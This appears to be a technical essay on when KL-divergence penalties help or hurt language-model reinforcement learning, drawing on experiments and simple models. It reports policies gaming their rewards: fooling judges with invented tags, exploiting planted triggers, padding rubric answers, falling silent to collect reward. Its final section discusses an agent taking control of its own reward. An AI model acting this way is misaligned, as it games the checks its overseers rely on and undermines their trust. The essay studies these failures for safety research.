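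Even when the reward is exact, preserving the variety of a model's outputs can be worthwhile, and training without a penalty can reduce that variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this loss to the objective of maximising average reward. A KL penalty counteracts the loss only when carefully tuned, and it doesn't remove the cause. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that rare successes count for more. This should be harder to do for long free-form answers, which are difficult to group and count.

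GX-Chen and colleagues keep the penalty and change the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks a common good answer z and gives every other good answer y the reward

$$r(z)+\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

At β = 0.001, the unusual proof gets a bonus of 0.001 × ln 1,500, or about 0.007, which is enough to make both proofs equally likely at the target. The researchers report better quality and diversity with both language models and models that design molecules.

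MARA is safe only if the check is close to exact. In the three-outcome model with a pass/fail reward, about one in 101 passing outputs is an exploit under the ordinary target. MARA would treat the exploit as a rare good answer and make it as likely as the correct one, so half of the outputs would be exploits. MARA therefore removes the protection that an ordinary penalty gives against rare exploits.

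### Which reasons survive, and at what price

With an exact reward, there are no reward errors to exploit, so the argument for chi-squared constraints based on proxy error no longer applies. Training can still cause forgetting, lower pass@k and narrow the range of answers. It can also become unstable, but limiting drift from the sampling policy is often the better remedy for that.

Replay has generally reduced forgetting more than a penalty has, and it can also take less compute. Li, Zhou and colleagues' method needs the starting model only before training, to produce eight answers per question, whereas a KL penalty needs it throughout. Song and colleagues' replay needs no reference model and needed only a few per cent of the training tokens. Developers can also detect forgetting with ordinary benchmarks, which cost much less than the expert judgements needed to find subtle exploits.

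The penalty is harder to replace as a way to keep outputs varied, because MARA depends on it and dividing rewards by probabilities requires a way to tell outcomes apart. But variety matters little to the many developers who need only one good answer per question.

Replay requires suitable data and some idea of which skills to protect. Someone adapting a model whose training data is private may have neither, though they can still sample the model's own answers. A penalty doesn't require choosing which skills to protect, so in principle it could protect skills that nobody thought to test. But in Li, Zhou and colleagues' mathematics results, the penalised model, which had trained only on database queries, lost at least as much mathematical ability as the unpenalised ones, which is a reason not to rely on this protection.

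## Where does the constraint turn from a gain into a cost?

A KL penalty tends to help when the reward is a model of human preferences and to lower accuracy when the reward is a reliable check. The HyperCLOVA X team, for example, set β to 0.1 for its reward model and to zero for answers that a program could check. At some point between these cases, tightening the constraint starts to lower true reward instead of raising it.

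### One task under two rewards

The most direct evidence comes from Ackermann and colleagues, who kept the task and starting models the same and changed only how they scored correctness during training. They trained two Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems with known answers. In some runs, a program compared the final answer with the right one and awarded up to 2 points. In the others, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored correctness from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled its scores to the same 2-point range. Both rewards added up to 3 points for format, so a well-formatted wrong answer could earn more than a badly formatted correct one.

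The table shows percentage accuracy on test problems after training. The smaller model's figures are means and standard deviations over three runs, and the larger model's are from single runs.

| | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 ± 0.3 | 72.9 | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 44.2 ± 1.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 ± 1.7 | 55.5 |
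| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 ± 1.0 | 75.7 | 41.0 ± 2.8 | 67.8 |

With the program as the reward, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 7.9 points and the larger model's by 0.5. With the judge, it raised the smaller model's score by 3.5 points and the larger model's by 53.6. The sign of the effect therefore changes at both sizes, although some of these differences are less certain than others. The 7.9-point loss is far larger than the variation between runs, but the 3.5-point gain is about one and a half times its standard error and could be chance. The penalty's effect on the smaller model shifted by 11.4 points between the two rewards, which is about four and a half standard errors. Three runs per cell make these estimates rough, but the choice of reward clearly changed the penalty's effect.

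I would trust the 53.6-point gain least as a measure of the effect's size, because luck can determine whether a run finds an exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, describes an experiment in which five of ten runs against a judge collapsed. A repeat of the larger model's run might therefore show a much smaller gap. The gain is also measured against a finished unpenalised run. In the judge run that Ackermann and colleagues plot for the smaller model, unpenalised accuracy peaked early, so stopping in time would have avoided part of the loss.

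The judge's task was easy because its prompt contained the right answer, yet the smaller policy still fooled it with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. Judges of open-ended work usually have no answer to compare with, which should make them easier to fool and a constraint more useful. But this judge was tiny by current standards, and larger ones may be harder to fool.

The researchers kept β = 0.05 from their earlier experiments without tuning it, and the formula for the tilted target implies that this value hardly constrains the final policy. The 2 points for a correct answer multiply its odds against a wrong answer in the same format by e^(2/0.05), or e⁴⁰, so the target policy is almost always right on any question that the starting model sometimes gets right. An exploit that gains 2 points from the judge gets the same factor. The penalty must therefore have acted mainly by changing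 the path of training, slowing useful learning in one case and exploits in the other. A longer run might shrink both effects.

The program's reward also had a weakness, because without regularisation the smaller policy favoured the easy format points over accuracy. The KL penalty did not fix this. Gradient regularisation did, and it beat the penalty in all four columns. The experiment is good evidence that the penalty can help or hurt depending on the reward, but it used only one value of β, so it can't show where the gain turns into a loss.

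### How the crossover moves

The three-outcome model can also cover cases between the two rewards. Good outputs start at 10% and score 1, while exploits score 1 + Δ. The table below varies Δ and the exploit's starting frequency. Its last two columns show the results for a developer who uses the same β for every proxy.

| Exploit's starting frequency | Δ | Best β | Good outputs at best β | Good outputs at β = 0.5 | Good outputs at β = 0.1 |
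|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.45 | 35% | 34% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.29 | 62.5% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 85% | 45% | 40% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 97.5% | 45% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | approaching 0 | 99% | 45% | 99% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 0.15 | 98% | 45% | 82% |

The best β falls smoothly as the exploit's margin shrinks or as the exploit becomes rarer. At β = 0.1, the policy is nearly useless if a one-in-a-thousand exploit outscores good outputs by one point, but nearly ideal if the margin is a tenth of a point. At β = 0.5, most of the proxies give about the same result, because the penalty limits how far the policy can optimize any proxy, good or bad.

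In this model, too much penalty is safer than too little. A developer who picks a penalty of 0.5 when the reward has no exploitable margin gets 45% good outputs instead of 99%. One who picks 0.1 when the margin is 1 can lose nearly all the good outputs. But these results describe the policy that training aims for under the penalty, and a developer who checks quality during the run can avoid the worse outcome.

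The change would be abrupt if optimisation went on forever. As β approaches zero, the share of good outputs falls to zero for any positive Δ, however small, and rises to 99% if Δ is exactly zero. Training of finite length makes the change gradual. If p is the exploit's starting frequency, exploits become as common as good outputs when

$$\lambda=\frac{1}{\beta}=\frac{\ln(0.1/p)}{\Delta}$$

For a one-in-a-thousand exploit, λ is 4.6 at Δ = 1 and 46 at Δ = 0.1. In the idealised run in which λ is training time, an exploit with a tenth of the margin therefore takes ten times as long to catch up. Making the exploit a thousand times rarer has a smaller effect, raising λ only from 4.6 to 11.5 at Δ = 1.

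Real training differs from this because it can reinforce only the answers it samples. A run that draws 51,000 answers, like the programming run with the fake test function, has about a 5% chance of producing a one-in-a-million exploit if nothing makes the exploit more common during training. A short run may therefore end before the true reward peaks. Adding a penalty to such a run only slows it down, even if the same penalty would be valuable in a run ten times as long. So if dropping the penalty was harmless in a small test, a developer can't assume it will still be harmless when training is scaled up.

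Gupta and Joshi report an experiment with eight biases planted in a judge. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. A 200-step comparison of runs with and without a penalty could therefore miss exploitation that begins later.

### Errors that training can find

A reward can be wrong without being exploitable. Suppose a check randomly accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones. A correct answer then gets an average reward of 0.7, and a wrong one gets 0.3. More optimisation still favours correct answers, so a penalty has no overoptimisation to prevent. But the errors shrink the gap in average reward between correct and wrong answers from 1 to 0.4. Because the tilted target depends on that gap divided by β, the same β now constrains the policy as much as a β 2.5 times larger would under an exact check.

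Random errors are thus a reason to *weaken* the penalty, although the natural response to an unreliable reward is to strengthen it. The evidence in Gupta and Joshi's survey mostly supports this. Random errors mainly slow learning, but they also lower final accuracy when there is a KL penalty or a fixed training budget. In one experiment, the rewards on 40% of questions were reversed, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% were wrong, so tolerance to these errors depends on the starting model.

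Planted triggers behave very differently. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which a check also accepted wrong answers if they contained a particular word. With "python" as the trigger, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean check. When the trigger was "Certainly" as the opening word, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

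In these experiments, the damage tracked the trigger's average reward advantage multiplied by its starting frequency. When each output has its own score, ordinary gradient ascent initially raises that score at a rate given by the same product. But in the tilted target, how soon an exploit takes over depends on frequency only through its logarithm.

The trigger results also suggest that a pass/fail check can be unsafe even though exploits can't outscore correct answers. The triggers only tied with correct answers, yet one of them destroyed the policy. A plausible reason is that the same word works on every problem, including those the model can't solve, as with the shared wrong strings in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiments. So Δ = 0 is enough to put the crossover at zero on a single prompt, but not when the same exploit works on many prompts.

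The effect of a check's overall error rate therefore depends on what kind of errors it makes. In one experiment in the survey, judges that were right at most 81% of the time left the policy worse than it started, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. In another, programming tests that accepted some incorrect programs raised the measured training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on unseen problems almost unchanged. The policy did not learn to produce more incorrect programs that passed the tests in 800 steps, so a penalty would have had nothing to prevent.

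### Accuracy among the best outputs

If exploits do their damage by reaching the top of the proxy's ranking, a proxy may be poor overall and still be safe to optimise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work this out in a simple model. They measure an output's true reward by its rank among the starting model's outputs, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, so the starting model averages 0.5. The proxy may shuffle these ranks in any way. Let u be an output's proxy rank and v(u) its true rank. At the tilted target, the average true reward is

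$$\frac{\int_0^1 v(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

The weight e^(u/β) is largest for the outputs the proxy ranks highest, and increasingly so as β falls. The KL divergence depends only on β, so proxies are easy to compare. The table applies the formula to a perfect proxy, one that reverses the order of the best 10% of outputs, and one that ranks the best 10% correctly but reverses the order of the rest.

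| β | KL divergence (nats) | Perfect ranking | Best 10% reversed | Other 90% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| approaching 0 | no limit | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

With the proxy that misorders only the best outputs, true reward peaks at about 0.925 near β = 0.04, then falls to 0.90 as the penalty weakens further. The proxy that gets 90% of the outputs backwards shows no such decline at weak penalties. It makes the policy worse than the starting model under a strong penalty but almost perfect under a weak one. A developer who started with a strong penalty and stopped when quality fell would have abandoned a proxy that needed more optimisation.

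The benefit of the penalty also shrinks smoothly in this model. If the proxy reverses the best share c of outputs, a well-chosen penalty can add at most about c/4 over no penalty. On a 100-point scale, that is 2.5 points when c is 10% and 0.25 points when c is 1%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a proxy that ranks the top 10% correctly is nearly enough, but only once the policy has moved a moderate distance. The proxy has to rank about the top 40% correctly to give near-optimal results at every divergence.

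Zhang and colleagues' condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because ranking the top outputs correctly includes keeping bad outputs out of the top. The proxy in the three-outcome model misplaces one output in a thousand, but it ranks that output above all the good ones, so it fails the condition completely. A developer also can't easily check the condition by sampling from the starting model, because that model produces few outputs of the highest quality and few exploits.

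Zhang and colleagues tried to make rewards more accurate among the best answers by writing better rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for answers to a particular prompt, and another model checks which criteria an answer meets. They had a language model compare pairs of very good answers and add criteria that told them apart. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model trained on the initial rubrics had a win rate against a stronger model of 21.7% on health questions and 37.2% on finance questions. Training on the refined rubrics raised these rates to 34.4% and 49.6%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, so the gains may partly reflect its biases. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, also rose from 0.300 to 0.351. The work compares rubrics rather than penalties, but ranking the best answers more accurately should lower the optimal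 β.

### Rubrics with weak and strong judges

Rubrics lie between reward models and exact checks, because each criterion looks like a pass/fail test but is marked by a language model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on medical and science questions, changing only the marking model. GPT-4o-mini, the weak marker, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong marker, agreed with the panel on 92% in both subjects.

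At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the policy had newly satisfied according to its marker and measured what share the whole panel rejected. With the weak marker, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the policy's new credit was unearned. With the strong marker, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

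On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak marker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong marker was still improving at the last checkpoint. A limit on divergence might have helped the first policy and would probably have held the second one back. If so, for this task and this amount of training, the constraint would switch from helping to hurting at a marker strength somewhere between the two.

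In the same runs, however, the panel preferred the starting model to the policy trained with the strong marker on 78.4% of prompts when it compared medical answers without a rubric. With the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and far less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and very little penalised errors or padding.

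Whether the strong marker's run had passed its peak depends on what counts as true reward. It hadn't by HealthBench, but by the panel's overall judgement it had gone well past the point where training helped. I find the panel's judgement more worrying, since HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics and also favours presence, which carries 76% of its weight. A KL penalty wouldn't necessarily have fixed the problem, though, because a divergence limit does little to stop answers from getting longer.

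These findings bear on the penalty only indirectly, because the researchers compared markers, not penalty strengths, and made only one run per setting. But they found an easy way to tell when training with the weak marker had gone far enough. They measured how much less probability the policy assigned to its rubric-guided answers when it was not given the rubric. In every run, this gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak marker's own score showed no sign of the peak. If such a signal proves reliable elsewhere, stopping early becomes practical for rewards that take a lot of work to audit, and a penalty has less to add.

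### Rewards from the model's own confidence

Training can also reward a policy for being confident, without any outside check on its answers. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four such rewards on programming problems. These rewards rely on confident answers being correct more often, but training on confidence weakens that link because it also makes the model more confident about its wrong answers.

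A simplified version shows what a KL penalty can and cannot do here. Suppose the reward is c ln π(y), where π is the policy's own probability for the output. The penalised objective is then

$$(c-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\ln\pi(y)]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$$

If β is positive but no greater than c, the best policy always gives the reference policy's most likely output. If β is greater than c, the best policy is proportional to the reference probability raised to the power β/(β − c). At β = 2c, for example, it squares the reference probabilities and rescales them. The penalty therefore prevents complete collapse only when β exceeds c, and even then the policy becomes a sharper version of the reference policy. Whether this sharpening is a gain or a loss on a given problem depends on whether the reference policy's most likely answer is right, and changing β adds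 no information about that.

Jin and colleagues average their rewards over the length of the answer, so this threshold does not apply directly, but the outcome was similar. In their main experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer within 100 steps under all four rewards. With a reward called self-certainty and no penalty, accuracy peaked at 15.2% and fell to 9.3% by step 200. With a penalty of β = 0.005, it peaked at 15.0% and was 13.0% when the run ended at step 80. This comparison favours the penalty, since the unpenalised run had 120 more steps in which to decline.

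For the other three rewards, the penalised runs finished 0.8 points higher, 0.3 points higher and 1.2 points lower than the unpenalised ones. The penalty slowed the loss of variety but did not prevent the collapse, and it barely changed the best accuracy reached during training. A penalty seems to be of little use when the proxy is this poor. A stronger one would preserve more of the starting model, but the developer already has that model without training.

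In one exception, Qwen3-4B scored 41.5% on a set of recent programming problems when trained on self-certainty, compared with 34.6% when trained on actual test results. Jin and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can use its own confidence without collapsing so badly. Size alone can't be the reason, because a 7-billion-parameter coding model did collapse. Perhaps Qwen3-4B's confident answers were right more often, which would make reinforcing them useful.

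### What decides the sign

The margin by which exploits outscore good outputs matters most in a long training run, because a policy that can find an exploit will eventually favour it, however small the margin. In a short run, the exploit's starting frequency matters at least as much. A divergence limit works worst against common exploits, as in the one-in-a-hundred case. A penalty helps most when the exploit is rare, its margin is large, and the run is long enough for the policy to reach it.

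When exploits and correct answers earn the same reward, the penalty helps only if the starting model's passing answers are more likely to be correct than those training would find. Results from Ackermann and colleagues' smaller model suggest that the penalty also does more harm when the starting model is weak. That model began at 3% accuracy, so it had much room to improve, and the penalty slowed it much more than it slowed the larger model, which began at 37.5%.

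A developer can estimate the margin better by auditing the highest-scoring outputs of a short unpenalised run, in addition to sampling from the starting model. It is hardest to estimate how far a long run will get, because the exploits that matter may not appear until late in the run.

### An experiment that would locate the crossover

Ackermann and colleagues varied the reward but used one penalty strength, and Mahmoud and colleagues varied the marker but not the penalty. The sweeps of β for InstructGPT and the regulatory simulations kept the type of reward fixed. Tracing the crossover would require combining a graded series of rewards with a sweep of penalties, which none of these experiments does. Theory doesn't fill the gap either. Gupta and Joshi note that existing analysis covers random errors but not errors that a policy can exploit under GRPO-style training.

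The experiment would not be hard to build. It needs a task whose answers can be checked exactly, such as GSM8K. The exact check is the true reward and is not used in training. The proxy is the same check with a planted flaw, a trigger that makes a wrong answer score 1 + Δ. Researchers could choose triggers that the starting model already uses at different rates, or set the rates by brief fine-tuning. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces *CHERRL*, a testbed that injects known biases into a judge for a similar purpose.

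Four margins including zero, three trigger frequencies, six penalty strengths including zero and five repeats make 360 runs. One of Ackermann and colleagues' GSM8K runs with the small policy and judge took 84 minutes on eight GPUs, so the whole grid would take about three weeks on the same hardware. Each run should continue well past the point where the unpenalised policy peaks, and the researchers should record both its best and final checkpoints. Otherwise the results would confuse the benefit of a penalty with the benefit of stopping in time. The researchers should also apply the KL penalty correctly, by subtracting the log-ratio from the reward.

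The zero-margin runs would be the most informative. If the three-outcome model describes real training accurately, the best β should fall steadily as the margin shrinks and reach zero when exploits score the same as correct answers. If it matters more that one trigger works on every problem, some positive β should remain best even at zero margin, and the crossover would lie closer to exact checks than that model predicts.

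## Would a self-interested developer keep the constraint?

Most safety measures cost a developer something, so competition gives each developer a reason to skip them. A constraint that improved the model would be an exception. The argument goes like this:

1. Developers want true performance. A high proxy reward is useful to them only as a means to it.
2. The rewards they train on are proxies that a policy can exploit.
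3. Under such a reward, a divergence constraint raises true performance.
4. So competition does not push developers to drop the constraint.

Besides these three premises, the conclusion requires that no other method raise true performance further at a similar cost. If one did, competition would push developers towards it, and they might drop the constraint. Anyone who also hopes the constraint will keep models safe has to assume that a developer acting for its own benefit would make it strong enough to prevent serious harm.

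### Who has made the argument

Published versions of this argument mostly concern safety techniques in general and respond to the idea of an "alignment tax", the extra burden of building a safe AI system instead of an unsafe one. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) argues that constraints often create a model's economic value. A model tuned to follow instructions produces a much narrower range of text than a raw pre-trained model, but far more of that text is useful. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* uses "windfall" for a safety investment that a company also expects to pay off within 3 to 12 months, and gives reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as an example. *The case for a negative alignment tax* describes a hypothetical technique that improves capabilities so clearly that everyone trying to build advanced AI has to adopt it.

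The success of RLHF is weak evidence about divergence constraints, because RLHF combines training on human preferences with a limit on how far that training moves the model. The training alone could account for all its commercial value. The InstructGPT ratings, which were poor at β = 0 and best with a small penalty, are more direct evidence.

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* comes closest to the argument about constraints. It discusses quantilisers, which rank options by proxy reward and pick at random from the top fraction q. A smaller q means more optimisation. The post proposes setting q from a measured bound on the proxy's errors, to get as much true value as that knowledge allows. In the comments, its author says this is the setting that the alignment researcher Abram Demski had asked for, one that gives "the most of what you want".

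A commenter on that post replies that developers will always be tempted to optimise a little more. Each step does little extra damage, so developers may notice the threshold only after crossing it, and they may need to coordinate to stay below it. A developer has a reason to step back if the damage shows up in its own product, so the objection is stronger when the damage appears late or falls on someone else.

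Commenters on *The case for a negative alignment tax* also dispute what the argument would achieve. One points out that safety research could make AI more useful on average while a dangerous system remained easier to build than a safe one. Another argues that RLHF teaches models to avoid behaviour people can recognise as bad, which hides the remaining failures and makes the product more attractive.

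### Testing the premises

Developers want true performance, but mostly the part that customers notice soon. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* describes startups as short-sighted, with tight feedback loops and plans that often cover only the next month or two. A flaw that takes years to appear has little effect on such plans. Developers also track progress with benchmarks, which are proxies too. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, HealthBench scores were still rising under the strong marker, although a panel of judges preferred the starting model's answers overall. A developer who watched only HealthBench would have seen no reason for a constraint.

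Evidence supports the premise that reward models are exploitable, even after developers try to repair them. Baldo and colleagues collected the exploits that a counselling policy had found and built about 15,000 comparisons in which the better reply avoided them. They added these to the roughly 30,000 comparisons behind the original reward model and retrained it. Its accuracy hardly changed (78.6% against 78.5%), and the quality of a policy trained on it again rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. The new exploits were mostly different from the old ones. Training on several turns of conversation instead of single replies did not prevent the decline either.

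The premise about true performance holds in fewer cases. When an accurate automatic check supplies the reward, a divergence penalty tends to lower accuracy, and many developers have dropped it. The argument therefore applies mainly to learned rewards, and even with those, the penalty doesn't reliably beat early stopping or gradient regularisation. Two other methods repair the reward during training so that optimisation can continue.

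### Adding penalties as exploits appear

Baldo and colleagues call their method Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs with their reward-model scores and looks for bad habits among the outputs that scored above their group's average. It can add one penalty at a time, each a short description of a habit, such as asking several questions at once. A smaller model checks every training output against the current list, and each penalty that applies subtracts 0.5 from the reward. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled outputs triggers it.

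The table compares Dynalize with training on the reward model alone. Counselling scores run from 1 to 6 and writing scores from 0 to 100.

| | Counselling, best checkpoint | Counselling, step 200 | Writing, best checkpoint | Writing, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With Dynalize, quality peaked higher and later, and fell less afterwards. The same language model wrote the penalties and graded the results, which could have favoured Dynalize, but two other graders also rated it clearly higher on counselling.

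Both runs included a KL term from the recipe for Kimi K2.5, so these results don't show that Dynalize can replace a constraint. Lambert reports that the Kimi recipes use no reference policy, so the term probably limits drift from the sampling policy. A developer choosing between Dynalize and a penalty for drifting from the starting model would learn more from a comparison of the two, with the penalty well tuned.

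Dynalize also can't penalise an exploit until it has become fairly common. Each sample contains two outputs for each of 16 prompts, and a new penalty needs examples from at least two of those prompts. If 10% of outputs contain an exploit, a sample has an 84% chance of meeting this condition. If one output in a thousand does, the chance that any of the 40 samples in a 200-step run meets it is about 2%. That may not matter for a verbal habit, which does little harm while it is rare, but it matters a great deal if a single instance is serious.

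### Refreshing the proxy with expert feedback

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) study a cycle in which a developer trains a policy against a proxy, collects written expert feedback on the policy's current outputs, uses it to update the proxy, and resumes training. Depending on the version, the developer updates the proxy when overoptimisation appears or at fixed intervals.

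The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. Stronger Claude models acted as the expert, and their scores, out of 100, served as the true reward. Training directly on the expert's scores raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for experiment plans. The table shows how much of that gain each cheaper method achieved.

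| | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original proxy, stopped when the expert's score fell | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy given new marking rubrics | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Proxy fine-tuned on a smaller amount of feedback | about 80% | 100% |
| Proxy fine-tuned on a larger amount of feedback | 100% | 100% |

Fine-tuning the proxy raised the gain from about 3 points to between 31 and 39 for stories, and from about 7 points to 18 for experiment plans. The smaller gains come from runs stopped near their best point, so fine-tuning the proxy did much better than early stopping. None of the story-writing runs used a KL penalty, so there is no penalised run to compare them with.

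Part of the improvement comes from the first round of fine-tuning, before any refresh. To separate the two effects, Ye and Benton restarted story training with proxies from different rounds. Proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the full gain, but the first-round proxy, which had seen only the starting model's outputs, did not. Written feedback also mattered. When they trained the proxy on the expert's numerical scores alone, the policy overoptimised within 200 steps of every update.

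Over the length of these runs, frequent refreshing replaced the KL penalty, at least for stories. Training still had to be stopped at some point, because even direct training on the expert's scores eventually produced repetitive outputs, and the researchers ended it by hand. They also found overoptimisation hard to reverse. Refreshing delays the peak in true performance, so a developer who can afford enough feedback may finish training before reaching it. The experiments used only one or two runs per method, and human experts may be less consistent than the models that replaced them.

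A developer who wants the best model would therefore often do better to spend money improving the proxy than to keep the policy close to its starting point. A light constraint may still help, as it did in Coste and colleagues' experiments with several reward models.

### The best strength for the developer and for others

If no substitute is available and the developer chooses β purely for performance, the best β is 0.29 in the three-outcome model where exploits outscore good outputs by one point. This assumes the developer treats an exploit as an ordinary failure, with no value and no penalty.

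Suppose each exploit also harms someone other than the developer or the customer. Let a good output be worth 1, and define net value as the share of good outputs minus the total harm per output. The table shows which β gives the highest net value and what happens if the developer keeps β at 0.29.

| Harm per exploit | Best β for net value | Good outputs | Exploits | Net value at that β | Net value at β = 0.29 |
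|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 62.5% | 19% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 59% | 10% | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 30% | 1.2% | 0.18 | −1.25 |
| 100 | no training | 10% | 0.1% | 0.00 | −18.1 |

When the harm is small, the two optima are close. At a harm of 10, the better constraint halves the share of good outputs, which the developer would see as a large loss of performance. Above a harm of about 47, any training against this proxy makes the overall result worse.

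The gap is wider if customers like the exploit. In Liu, Mou and colleagues' simulated regulations, for example, one plan saved a traveller money at an airline's expense. If a developer values such outputs as highly as good ones, its best β approaches zero, and nearly every output becomes an exploit. The developer then has no self-interested reason to keep a constraint. Liability could give it one. A developer who had to pay 10 for each exploit in the table would voluntarily choose a β of 0.72.

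Rare harms are also hard for a developer to notice. If a model causes a serious harm once in ten thousand outputs, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of revealing it. Training could have raised the rate of that harm a hundredfold, from one in a million, with a divergence of only 0.0004 nats.

A limit designed for safety would directly restrict how much more common any output can become. Quantilisers do this, because an output in the top fraction q becomes 1/q times as likely and every other output disappears. For any harm c(y) that is never negative,

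$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[c(y)]\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c(y)]$$

At q = 0.01, a harm that occurs once in a million outputs can rise to at most one in ten thousand. The quantiliser's KL divergence is ln(1/q), or 4.6 nats. A KL limit of 4.6 nats would allow another policy to cause the same harm in about 38% of its outputs.

*When to use quantilization* applies this bound to a loss that the developer's specified reward fails to measure. If the reference policy's average hidden loss is k, the loss under a quantiliser can reach k/q, so halving q doubles the possible loss. Choosing q therefore means trading the measured reward against that guarantee. A developer who doesn't bear the hidden loss has no reason to count it and will choose a smaller q than the people who bear it would. The guarantee also depends on the reference policy, because a harm already common under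 that policy can become much more common.

### When the reference policy is only an imitation

Tightening the limit for safety works only if policies close to the reference policy behave acceptably. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that they may not, because the reference policy is usually a model that predicts what people would do. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, but an imitation of that person takes it 1% of the time. A policy that copies the imitation exactly has zero KL divergence from it, and the person's divergence from the imitation is only 0.01 nats. But the policy's divergence from the person is infinite, because the policy sometimes takes an action the person never takes.

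Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the behaviour it has seen, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. For every program that imitates people, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues the highest possible reward. Both fit the data so far, so if the switch takes 100 extra bits of code, the imitator must give at least a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ share of its belief to programs that switch.

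A policy that makes the same switch therefore has a divergence of at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69 nats, over its whole future. That is large for one short answer but tiny for a long-running agent. Over a million tokens, it averages less than 0.0001 nats per token. The bound holds even if the people being imitated would never act that way. More training data hardly helps, because the only term that grows is the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet, which grows extremely slowly.

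The danger arises only if near-maximal reward is harmful, for example because an agent could get it only by taking control of its own reward. Cohen and colleagues found a milder version of the effect in an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. The policy played a teacher and received reward for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. They limited the policy's total divergence from Mixtral, the reference policy, to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

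With a divergence limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. A silent student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward each time, so reward accumulated over many empty exchanges. Most of the policy's divergence came from the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the policy stayed silent less consistently. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated the untrained model's teaching above the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat policy's in 85%. In longer conversations with the same total limit, silence was at least as common, which suggests that a developer should watch total divergence as well as the average per token.

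A developer would easily notice a silent teacher, so ordinary testing would catch this particular failure. The experiment didn't show that high-reward behaviour is usually simple, which the theorem requires, and Mixtral is far from the idealised imitator. The experiment does show that a policy can make an unusual but simple behaviour permanent with a modest divergence.

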